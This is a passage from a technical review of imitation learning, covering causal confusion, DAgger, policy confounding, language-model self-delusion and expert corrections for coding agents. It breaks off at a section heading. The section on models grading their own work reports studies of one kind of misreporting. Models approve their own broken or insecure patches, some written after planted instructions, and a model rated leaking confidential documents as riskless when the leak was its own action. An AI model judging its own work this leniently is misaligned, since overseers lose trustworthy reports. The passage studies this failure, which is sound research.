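The best predictor never brakes, because in the recording a pedestrian is unlikely when the light is off. Of the frames with the light off, 10 contain a pedestrian and 790 don't. The network will report a pedestrian in about 10 of the frames that have one and 24 of those that don't, so its report is right only 29% of the time, and the best guess is that the driver isn't braking. When the car drives itself, the light is off because the car didn't brake, so the light is not evidence about the road. If we leave the light out of the calculation, a reported pedestrian is real 89% of the time.

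This is the same error as in the bandit. The pedestrian is partly hidden from this network, and the driver's past braking is evidence about the pedestrian. The distinction between a misspecified model and a hidden confounder is therefore less sharp than the dispute suggests.

The remedy still depends on whether the learner can observe what the expert relies on. If the network misread fewer than 1.25% of frames, the best predictor would brake for pedestrians again, so better vision solves that problem, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. But better vision won't give a car access to a weather forecast. Spencer and colleagues agree with de Haan and colleagues that cloning fails even with infinite data if the expert relies on something the learner can't observe.

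Their experiments support the view that many reported failures came from weak training. With 25 demonstrations per task, carefully trained clones scored 3,258 on the hopping robot, compared with the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 on the hill task, compared with −99.6. But these were the standard tasks, where de Haan's clones also came close to the expert when they weren't given the previous action. Spencer and colleagues also say they repeated de Haan's experiments with better optimisation and other kinds of model and got "reasonable results".

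De Haan and colleagues are right that limited learners' errors concentrate on inputs that record the policy's own recent behaviour, so engineers know where to look. Spencer and colleagues correctly explain why this happens when nothing is hidden, and therefore when more data and a better model will be enough.

### DAgger and its error bounds

The standard remedy for covariate shift works without settling this dispute. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it as DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It goes as follows:

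1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself and gets into situations of its own making.
3. For each of these situations, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

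In early rounds, the expert may also take control some of the time, because a poor policy wastes effort on situations a better one would never reach.

In the pedestrian example, one round is enough to change the car's behaviour. Suppose the car that never brakes drives through 1,000 simulated frames, 200 of them with a pedestrian. The light stays off throughout, and the expert answers "brake" 200 times. In the combined data, 210 of the frames with the light off contain a pedestrian and 1,590 don't. When the light is off, a reported pedestrian is now real 81% of the time, up from 29%, so the best prediction is to brake.

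Ross and colleagues also show how much cloning can cost. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in a situation *the expert* gets into. A mistake can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case everything goes wrong from then on, so

extra cost of cloning ≤ T²ε.

Long tasks can come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Given the correct previous item, it makes a mistake once in a thousand predictions, or 0.1 mistakes per 100 items. If it uses its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per 100 items, compared with a bound of 10.

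For a policy with error rate ε in the situations *it* gets into, the result is

extra cost ≤ uTε.

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1, and the bound for 100 steps and ε = 0.001 drops from 10 to 0.1. If a single mistake sends the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger reaches a bound of this kind, plus a constant, because its training data come to resemble the policy's own runs. This guarantee requires roughly uT rounds. Spencer and colleagues restate the T² bound with ε also measured in the learner's own situations, which obscures why the two results differ.

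DAgger requires the expert's time during training. People find it hard to give the right steering angle for a car that doesn't respond to them, and it would be unsafe to put a human driver into every dangerous situation that a half-trained policy might reach. Spencer and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses only existing recordings and a simulator. They run the learner in the simulator to see how often it gets into each kind of situation, then weight each recorded example by that frequency divided by the expert's.

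In the pedestrian example, frames with a pedestrian and the light off make up 1% of the recording but 20% of the car's own run, so each counts twenty times. Frames with the light on never occur in the car's own run, so they are not counted. With this weighting, a reported pedestrian is real 89% of the time, the same as when we left the light out.

Reweighting only works if the expert has been in every situation the learner will reach, even if only rarely, because a situation missing from the recordings can't be given more weight. Spencer and colleagues prove that reweighting keeps the extra error proportional to T, but they couldn't show the benefit in practice because plain cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks that it left little room for improvement.

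Ortega and colleagues observe that DAgger adds little when nothing is hidden and the model can reproduce the expert's choices exactly. Both bounds are consistent with this, because ε is then zero and neither bound allows any extra cost. Spencer and colleagues call this case the easy regime.

When a variable such as the ice forecast is hidden from the learner, the learner still needs the expert's answers unless further assumptions hold, such as those behind the methods of Vuorio and colleagues. The expert must also know the hidden fact about the learner's run. Someone who sees the car's camera images but not the forecast can't tell the car when to slow down.

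### Robots that use their history too little

For several years, robotics researchers dealt with the copycat problem by leaving history out of the policy's input, and many of the best robot policies still use only the current camera images. This fails on tasks that require memory. For example, a robot that has to put exactly two scoops into a bowl must keep track of whether it has already added one.

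Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether newer policies still copy their last action. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous action alone, once on human demonstrations and once on a policy's own runs. If a policy's actions are more predictable than the humans', it relies too heavily on its last action. Older regression policies, which output a single best estimate of the next action, had this problem. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a short sequence of movements, had the opposite problem, because their actions were much less predictable than the humans'. Even with a long history as input, they scored between 0.01 and 0.1 on a ratio where 1 means as predictable as the humans.

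Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. They call this extra task *past-token prediction*, where a token is one action. It forces the network to retain information about what has already happened. In four real-world tasks, such as counting scoops and swapping one mug for another, policies trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average, against 15% for policies without history. Policies that received the history but weren't trained on past-token prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

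At run time, the policy can also check its memory against the robot's record of its own actions, by proposing several movement sequences and choosing the one whose reconstructed past best matches that record. With five proposals instead of one, the success rate rose by about five percentage points on three difficult simulated tasks.

A policy should therefore depend on past actions as much as the expert does, which may be a lot. Hiding all past actions to prevent copying could make a diffusion policy worse.

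Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that the range of histories in a policy's training data matters more than what its network retains. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can cover only a tiny share of them. To test this, they had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password on a keypad and also trained its policy to output how many buttons it had already pressed, which should have been ideal help. Its counts became more accurate on unseen human demonstrations. On the robot's own runs, however, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to count from details specific to expert runs.

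Their own method shortens the history. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, processes the robot's camera images once a second and picks out *key frames*, such as the moment a button goes down or a drawer opens. The policy receives only these frames and the current view, so a robot that misses the sugar three times before getting a spoonful has the same history as a demonstrator who succeeded at once.

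| Real-world task | Key frames | Past-token prediction | Full history | Current view only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Swapping mugs | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Stacking puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Searching drawers for a key | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

A slightly modified version of past-token prediction helped where past movements show how far the task has progressed. But a robot pulling its arm back from a drawer looks the same whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed. With full history, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. In the demonstrations, a hand moving to the bowl normally held marshmallows, but the robot's own movement to the bowl wasn't evidence that it was holding any.

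Key frames also have drawbacks. Someone has to specify which events matter for each task. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to respond, which is too slow for some moments in the mug task. It can also misclassify an empty-handed drop as successful, which makes the robot finish too early.

Sobol Mark and colleagues also found that, on the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse, but with enough of them it did as well as the policy that used key frames. In the dispute over causes, Spencer and colleagues would predict this result, since the human operators relied only on what the robot's cameras could record.

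### Correcting a robot while it works

A paper from November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, takes de Haan's side. It starts from a large pretrained robot policy that nobody wants to retrain for each new site. A person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and a small add-on network learns from these moments. The add-on outputs a correction, which the robot adds to the large policy's action. Its training target is the difference between the two:

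correction = operator's action − base policy's action.

The paper proves that showing the add-on what the base policy was about to do defeats the purpose of training a correction. Because the base action is both an input and a term in the target, the add-on can copy it with a minus sign, which leaves the operator's entire action to be learned. Training the correction then becomes mathematically identical to training a new policy by behaviour cloning, and the small network has to learn from scratch a task at which the large one has just failed.

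The solution is to give the add-on only the size of the intended movement, not the base action itself. In a simulated task where a robot places a soft pad on a target, the base policy succeeded 57.5% of the time and the corrected policy 95.0%. When the researchers gave the add-on the base action, success fell to 40.0%, below the base policy's own rate. On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, two hours of human takeovers raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in, reached 20.0% with the same two hours. Each real-robot rate comes from 30 attempts.

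The paper presents the shortcut as a form of causal confusion that "no amount of data removes". That is true of the mathematical identity, but the bad performance would disappear with unlimited takeovers and a large enough network, because the add-on would learn the operator's action correctly and the robot would do what the operator does. The add-on fails because it is small and has seen only a few corrections, the two conditions that Spencer and colleagues blame. As with the masked dashboard, hiding an input helps a limited learner even though an unlimited one wouldn't need it.

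### Policy confounding: habits without an expert

The misleading correlations so far came from an expert's recordings, but in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, the agent can create one itself. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. This routine makes being in the printer room a reliable sign that someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy.

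Suau and two co-authors named this *policy confounding* in 2024. In a simple example, an agent starts at position 2 in a corridor with positions 0 to 6, a key near the left end and a door at the right end. It earns a reward for reaching the door with the key, and it can see both its position and whether it has the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key by the time it reaches position 6, so its network can ignore whether it has the key and rely on position alone. If someone then starts the agent at position 6 without the key, it heads straight for the door.

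Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation that the network uses, here the position. Formally, the policy confounds Φ if the expected reward, or what happens next, differs between observing Φ(s) and setting it by intervention, written do(Φ(s)). An agent that has walked to position 6 by its usual route will get the reward, but an agent that someone has placed there might not, because it may or may not have the key.

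Schulte and Poupart argued that an agent can safely learn from its own experience if it has access to the causes of its actions. This agent has that access, since the key is in its input, but its network drops the information because the agent's habits have made it redundant.

The correlation also grows as the agent improves. If the agent moves at random, it has the key in 83% of its visits to position 6. If it chooses the best action nine times out of ten, it has the key in 99.9% of them, which leaves almost no experiences that could teach it to check for the key.

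Suau finds a partial remedy in a quantity that many algorithms already compute. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of all the situations and actions that look the same to the network. Suau shows that it equals

(1 − p) × (value of this case − average value of the other cases),

where *p* is how often this exact combination of situation and action occurs among those that look alike. Common cases therefore count for less and rare ones for more. Take the agent that chooses well nine times out of ten. At position 6, moving right with the key has a value of 1 but an advantage of only 0.006. Moving right without the key has a value of 0 and an advantage of −0.994. An agent that learns from the plain values gets a strong push to the right each time it succeeds. With advantages, the many routine successes barely change the policy, and a single failure changes it a lot.

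In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages also did well when Suau forced them off their usual route, while agents trained on plain values did badly. Many implementations of PPO, a popular training algorithm, rescale the advantages within each batch of experience, and this rescaling removed the benefit in the key-and-door task. Larger batches helped the agents trained on plain values in two of the three worlds. Suau and the 2024 co-authors had designed all three worlds to bring out the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones. Advantages can only give more weight to experiences that the agent still has, so they can't help it learn from failures at the door once its habits are so fixed that it never gets there without the key.

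## Language models and game players that take their own output as evidence

Suppose someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper, and the model gives "Maxwell" a probability of 20% and spreads the rest over other names. It samples "Maxwell", and the statement that Maxwell is the author becomes part of its input for the next step. People who write such a sentence have usually looked at the title page, so say they are right 95% of the time. A model that treats its own sentence like one of theirs now gives Maxwell 95% and may go on to describe Maxwell's career. The correct probability is still 20%, because the name came from the model's own sampling.

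In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use the Maxwell example to show how self-delusion could arise in language models. Here the hidden fact is anything that the human writers of the training text could see but that isn't available to the model.

The telling sign of self-delusion is that making a guess raises a model's confidence when nothing else has changed. A wrong name alone is not proof, since the model may have learned something false.

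### Showing a model its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested for this sign almost directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then prompted it again for a final answer, with its first answer either left visible or replaced with "xx". Some prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model.

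When there was no advice, the model received no new information about the city between the two prompts, so its confidence in its first answer should have stayed the same. When that answer was hidden, its confidence stayed the same to within 0.001 on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

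This is what the conditioning formula predicts, but the model might just have copied the answer it saw. To check, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the planted answer in 74.5% of cases and from its own in only 8.8%, so it wasn't copying blindly. It may still have copied on the latitude questions, where it was often unsure.

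Kumaran and colleagues describe a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments, which would have the same effect. They also found a bias that self-delusion can't explain. When the model couldn't see its own answer, opposing advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

### Models that grade their own work

Developers often ask a coding model to check its own work before anyone runs it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models' ratings of work depend on where it appears in the conversation. In the baseline, the user presented code or an action in a fresh conversation and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the same work appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in its next one.

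In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. A test suite then showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Who wrote the patch | Fresh conversation | Same reply | Next reply |
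|---|---|---|---|
| The model that rates it | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| A different model | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The ratings became less accurate mainly because broken patches received higher scores. In another experiment, instructions planted in the code had led the models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

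Telling a model "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias therefore comes from the form of the conversation rather than from being told who wrote the text. This fits self-delusion. A competent programmer who submits a patch usually believes that it works, so a model that reads its own patch as the work of such a programmer would treat the submission as evidence that the patch works.

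One result fits the self-delusion explanation less well. If a model treated everything in its own part of the conversation as an expert's work, it should also have been too lenient toward another model's patch placed there. In the coding experiments, that effect was weak or absent. Seven of the ten models judged essays by other authors more harshly when the essays appeared as their own. Models' recognition of their own style may play a part, but Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Their results show that models judge their own actions too leniently, and self-delusion is one plausible cause.

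### When a bad context is enough

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the relative drop in how often a model recovers from errors when they are in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%. The average over 14 models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

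Self-delusion can't be the whole explanation, because no fact about 1 + 1 is hidden from the model. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge they needed. Tsui blames the fine-tuning data, in which people rarely make a mistake and then correct it. This is covariate shift. When Tsui fine-tuned one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

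The headline figure comes from planted errors. When Tsui instead showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them and may have been unable to recognize the rest. Training models to correct artificial errors doesn't always help. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), such training did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the artificial errors covered more than 95% of the mistakes the models really made.

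Long tasks raise a similar problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier totals in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling the errors.

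Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that fully trusted its own wrong total and then added correctly would therefore have got full marks, so self-delusion of that kind can't explain this result.

They explain this as imitation. A language model continues its context in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with errors. Suppose 90% of the records in the training data come from careful clerks, who make mistakes in 1% of their entries, and 10% from careless clerks, who make mistakes in 30%. Before any mistake, the chance that the next entry is wrong is about 4%. After a mistake in the first entry, the clerk is probably careless, and the chance rises to 23%. A model that draws its next entry from this prediction will start to make careless mistakes, even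 though it could have added correctly.

Wrong text from another source can have the same effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models incorrect draft solutions to difficult problems. The drafts for each task came from a fixed set of three models, so most of the tested models were given another model's mistakes. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. It still fell substantially when the prompt said that the draft was wrong, which suggests that a draft can influence a model even when the model isn't treating it as evidence of the truth. On one set of competition problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 barely changed. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

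The harm also depends on the task and the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with a history of either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. Under the shorter prompts, results with the two histories were indistinguishable on the main measure of similarity to the correct replies. Under one overloaded prompt, models that saw their own replies strayed from the correct ones within ten turns and never recovered.

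### The stock trader and the three cards

In the running-sum task, the model in effect inferred what kind of agent was keeping the record. Douglas and colleagues base their theory on the idea that a model can be wrong about both the hidden facts of its situation and the kind of agent that will act next.

Their stock-trading example illustrates the error about hidden facts. An expert who knows whether a stock is about to rise buys if it is, sells if it isn't, and always makes a profit. As in the prize-or-frog game, a model trained on records that omit what the expert knew buys or sells at random, predicts a profit every time, and loses money half the time.

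A card game with no hidden information illustrates the error about the agent. The player lays down a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows. A player who starts with a diamond and plays a heart in either later round loses.

Suppose we train a model on 800 games by players who choose at random. About 400 games open with a diamond, and players complete the set and win in 100 of those. The other 400 open with a heart, and players win 200 of those. We then ask the model to play as in a winning game. Only 100 of the 300 winning games opened with a diamond, so the model opens with a diamond a third of the time.

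Yet this model would win every game it opened with a diamond. Every winning game with that opening continued with two more diamonds, so the model would do the same. It avoids the diamond because most players in the data would have spoiled the hand later. The model chooses its action as if a less competent player were going to finish the game, which Douglas and colleagues call *predictor-policy incoherence*. An assistant with this fault would avoid plans that need several good steps in a row, even if it could carry out every step.

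### Retraining on successful runs

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, train it on those and repeat. In 300 games, the first model opens 100 with a diamond and wins them all. It opens 200 with a heart and wins 100. Half of its wins now begin with a diamond, so the next model opens with a diamond half the time. The same calculation gives the later rounds:

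| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Copying the random players' wins at first makes the opening worse than random, though the model wins more often because it plays the later rounds well. From then on, each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond wins twice as often as a heart. In general,

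new probability of an action ∝ old probability × chance of winning after that action.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in any game of limited length with finitely many situations and actions, provided the starting policy gives every action some probability in every situation. If no player in the data ever opened with a diamond, retraining couldn't introduce that opening. The proof also doesn't establish how many rounds of retraining are needed. If one action won 51% of the time and another 50%, it would take 35 rounds to double the odds of choosing the better one over the other.

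### Experiments with a padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues trained small Decision Transformers to test both parts of the theory. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs together with their results. The user gets it to act by writing the desired result, such as "success", into the input and letting the model fill in the actions. Ortega and colleagues had warned that this can itself cause self-delusion, because they regard choosing a goal as an action. Writing "success" in advance gives the model no evidence about where the prize is.

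The padlock game has 15 switches, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are always the same, and five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code and flip only the switches that don't match it. The model can learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five.

In a smaller version with three changing digits, a model that copies the experts might flip each of the three unknown switches once, in order. This takes it through four of the eight possible combinations, so the lock opens in half of all games. But the model predicts with near certainty that the lock has opened, because an expert who made those flips would have opened it.

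Douglas and colleagues measured this error as the distance between the model's predicted chance of success and the true one, with zero for a perfect forecast. In the full game, the error fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773 after the model trained on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining couldn't supply the missing digits. A model that had seen only random play opened 0.05% of locks, so the expert records were still valuable for learning the fixed part of the code.

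The researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible tic-tac-toe games, asked it to win against a random opponent, and twice fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. When moving second, it rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there.

The model played better after retraining, but its measured incoherence didn't fall steadily. For the player who moved first, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a fall only in the long run. But the experiment doesn't show that greater coherence made the model play better.

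### When retraining cures the delusion and when it confirms it

Ortega and colleagues warned that a model that learns again from its own text will confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining a model on its own actions removes them. Both are right, because they have different data in mind. Suppose the stock trader makes 1,000 trades, half of them purchases, and a new model trains on one of the following records:

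| Training data | Purchases that show a profit | Chance of profit the new model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's trades | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| The model's trades, with the market's results | 250 of 500 | 50% |
| The model's written accounts of trades, with results it made up | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| Only the model's profitable trades | 250 of 250 | 100% |
| The expert's and the model's trades, with real results but no names | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |

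The cure works when the record shows what the market did after the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues warn about text that the model generates without any feedback from the world. When a deluded trading model writes "I bought the stock and made a profit", it has produced both the action and the result, so the record always matches its delusion. This is consistent with their rule that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions.

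The proof also requires the hidden fact to be independent of the model's choice. This condition holds in a market that the model's trades don't affect, but it fails if the developer replays the expert's old trading days and picks days to match the model's choices. Recordings couldn't replace the expert in the bandit for the same reason.

The last two rows show two ways a developer could easily lose the benefit. Keeping only successful runs works in the card game, where the aim is to choose better cards, but it would leave the trader as overconfident as before because it removes every loss from the data. Mixing in the expert's records without labeling who made each trade removes only half of the error.

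This fix takes less work than the one in the DeepMind report because nobody has to ask an expert what they would have done. But it requires an environment where the model can act and fail. It also achieves less, because the trader learns that it is guessing but not which way the stock will move.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, it trains on its own answers, including its guesses, and a score for each. Whether these data can cure the delusion depends on the score. If a program runs the code the model wrote, or checks "Maxwell" against a library catalogue, the score carries information from outside the model. If the score reflects only how convincing the answer looks, an invented career for Maxwell may score well, and the delusion then survives.

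Even an accurate score corrects only behavior that affects the score. The stock trader earns the same on average whether it buys or sells, so rewarding profit does not improve its forecast. If it could also stay out of the market, and its losses were larger than its profits, the reward would train it to stay out. Developers who want a language model to detect when it is guessing therefore need tasks in which overconfidence lowers the score, or a score that takes the model's stated confidence into account.

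Douglas and colleagues suggest that common ways of training assistants, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, may improve them partly by reducing these two errors. The evidence from large models is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not get worse at the running sum even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because the training taught them to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that their reasoning never referred back to the earlier totals, since removing old turns from the context also helped models that don't reason.

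Tsui's results favour the more limited explanation. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 89% of cases that began with an error in its own reply, compared with 4.5% with reasoning switched off. Its training had given it a way of working that avoids the fault, but had not removed the fault in general. Two models that had only copied the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning also had much smaller blind spots, so a model can benefit from such training without going through it.

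Other biases persist in models that reason. Kumaran and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its own answer when it could see that answer. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about its code and found no consistent reduction in its leniency. Neither result refutes the theory, because training on mathematics and code may never have penalised these errors.

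The theory has not yet been tested on full-scale language models, which Douglas and colleagues list as a next step after their experiments on small networks and simple games. A direct test could use Kumaran and colleagues' method on questions whose answers the model can't know. Researchers would measure how much the model's confidence rises when it can see its own guess, then train one copy on its guesses with the true answers attached and another on the same guesses without them. If the theory holds for large models, this unjustified rise in confidence should shrink only in the copy that saw the true answers.

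## Coding agents corrected by a stronger model

For cars and robots, the expert that DAgger consults is usually a person with limited time. If the learner is a small language model, a larger one can serve as the expert and answer thousands of questions. Researchers have tried this mainly on *coding agents*, language models that fix bugs in software. An agent receives a description of the bug, then searches files, edits code and runs tests, usually with one command per turn. The model being trained is the *student*, and many papers call the expert the teacher.

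Before each turn, the agent reads the whole record of the run, which consists of the task, its own earlier reasoning and commands, and the computer's replies. Two agents with identical files are therefore in different situations if one has just written that the fault must be in the settings file. A wrong guess on turn 3 is still part of the input on turn 40, even if the agent has not changed any code.

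*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which the student had to repair a program that ignored a list of file patterns in its settings. The student opened the faulty file within its first few turns but didn't recognise the problem. It then repeatedly read the same three files in pieces of about fifty lines until it had used up 29 turns, and each rereading made its record look more like that of an agent that rereads files.

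The researchers also measured how far students drift from their expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the record at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the students' records with the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, although both students had trained on this expert's runs. Different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. The students' drift is covariate shift, though the measure also picks up harmless differences in style.

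### Letting the expert finish the run

Plain DAgger would ask the expert for one action at each of the student's turns. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives two practical objections. A single action can't be tested, because software tests judge a finished repair. And each question makes the expert process the long record afresh, which is expensive. The alternative, *on-policy expert corrections*, has the expert take over once and stay in charge:

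1. The student starts on a task.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. It receives the record so far, rewritten in the format it normally uses.
3. The expert works until it submits a repair. The researchers drop the run if the repair fails the tests, or if the student finished before the switch.
4. The student trains to reproduce the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the record as context, but it does not train to reproduce them.

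Leaving the student's turns out of the training target in step 4 is called *loss masking*. If the student acts for 12 turns and the expert for 20, the run supplies 20 training examples, each beginning with the student's 12 turns. The student learns how to continue from turns like these without learning to produce them.

The researchers tested a student model with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from GitHub, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. The student's starting score was 31.2%, after earlier training on 2,000 of Claude's runs.

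| Further training of the 32B student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

More ordinary expert data would also have helped, so the corrections account for about 4 of the 8.8 points, or 20 of the 500 problems. This is the difference between the last row and the second, which used nearly the same number of runs.

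### What masking changed

The researchers removed parts of the recipe one at a time to see which ones mattered. They did this for the 32B student and for a 7B student, which they tested on a different set of problems, SWE-bench Lite.

| | 7B student, Lite | 32B student, Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Without masking | 17% | 31.8% |
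| Without the filter for repetitive runs | 11% | 36.4% |

The filter in the last row removes runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least twenty times in a row. Some of these runs pass the tests because the problem was easy. They made up only 8.46% of the 7B data and 3.63% of the 32B data, but keeping them lowered scores by 6 and 3.6 points, respectively.

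Training the 32B student on its own turns cancelled almost all the benefit of training on the expert's. Douglas and colleagues showed that a model can improve by retraining on its own successful games, but their method relies on good actions succeeding more often, and an expert that finishes the run weakens this link. Suppose the student would solve a problem 40% of the time after a good opening and 10% after a bad one. Keeping only its successes makes good openings four times as common relative to bad ones. If the expert takes over and succeeds 65% of the time after a good opening and 60% after a bad one, the same filter makes good openings only 8% more common relative to bad ones. Unless its turns are masked, the student then trains on its bad openings at almost their usual rate, all from runs the expert completed successfully.

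The researchers used GPT-5 to classify why repairs failed the tests, and the results fit this account. Failure to follow instructions accounted for 40.8% of the failed repairs before training, 24.2% after the full method and 47.0% after training without masking, so the student trained on its own turns kept failing in the same way. But misplaced credit can't fully explain the results, because training on runs that the 32B student had completed successfully without an expert's help also lowered its score severely.

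It is unclear why masking made no difference to the 7B student, because the two experiments differed in much more than model size. The 7B student's expert was an open 32B model rather than Claude, and that model had itself learned from Claude's runs. The student had learned from Claude's runs too, so its turns may have resembled the expert's too closely for masking them to matter. The researchers also mixed 1,000 original Claude runs into the 7B student's data to stabilise training.

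Masking can make a difference for small models. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) masked a different kind of turn, expert commands that had produced errors. Keeping these turns as context without training on them worked better than deleting them, for both 7B and 32B models. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over 2 points from the same technique.

The equal scores at 7B are also weak evidence that masking had no effect. Lauffer and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars for the solve rates. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, so a 17% solve rate is about 51 problems. With so few problems, a real difference of three or four percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

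The gap of 8.2 points at 32B is much less likely to be due to chance. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of coding agent three times each in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, and each kind's scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Given that spread, the 4-point gain over pure expert data is probably real too, but less certain. A test of when to switch is inconclusive because students trained on runs with early, middle and late switches solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems, a difference of eight problems at most.

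### Alternating by turn

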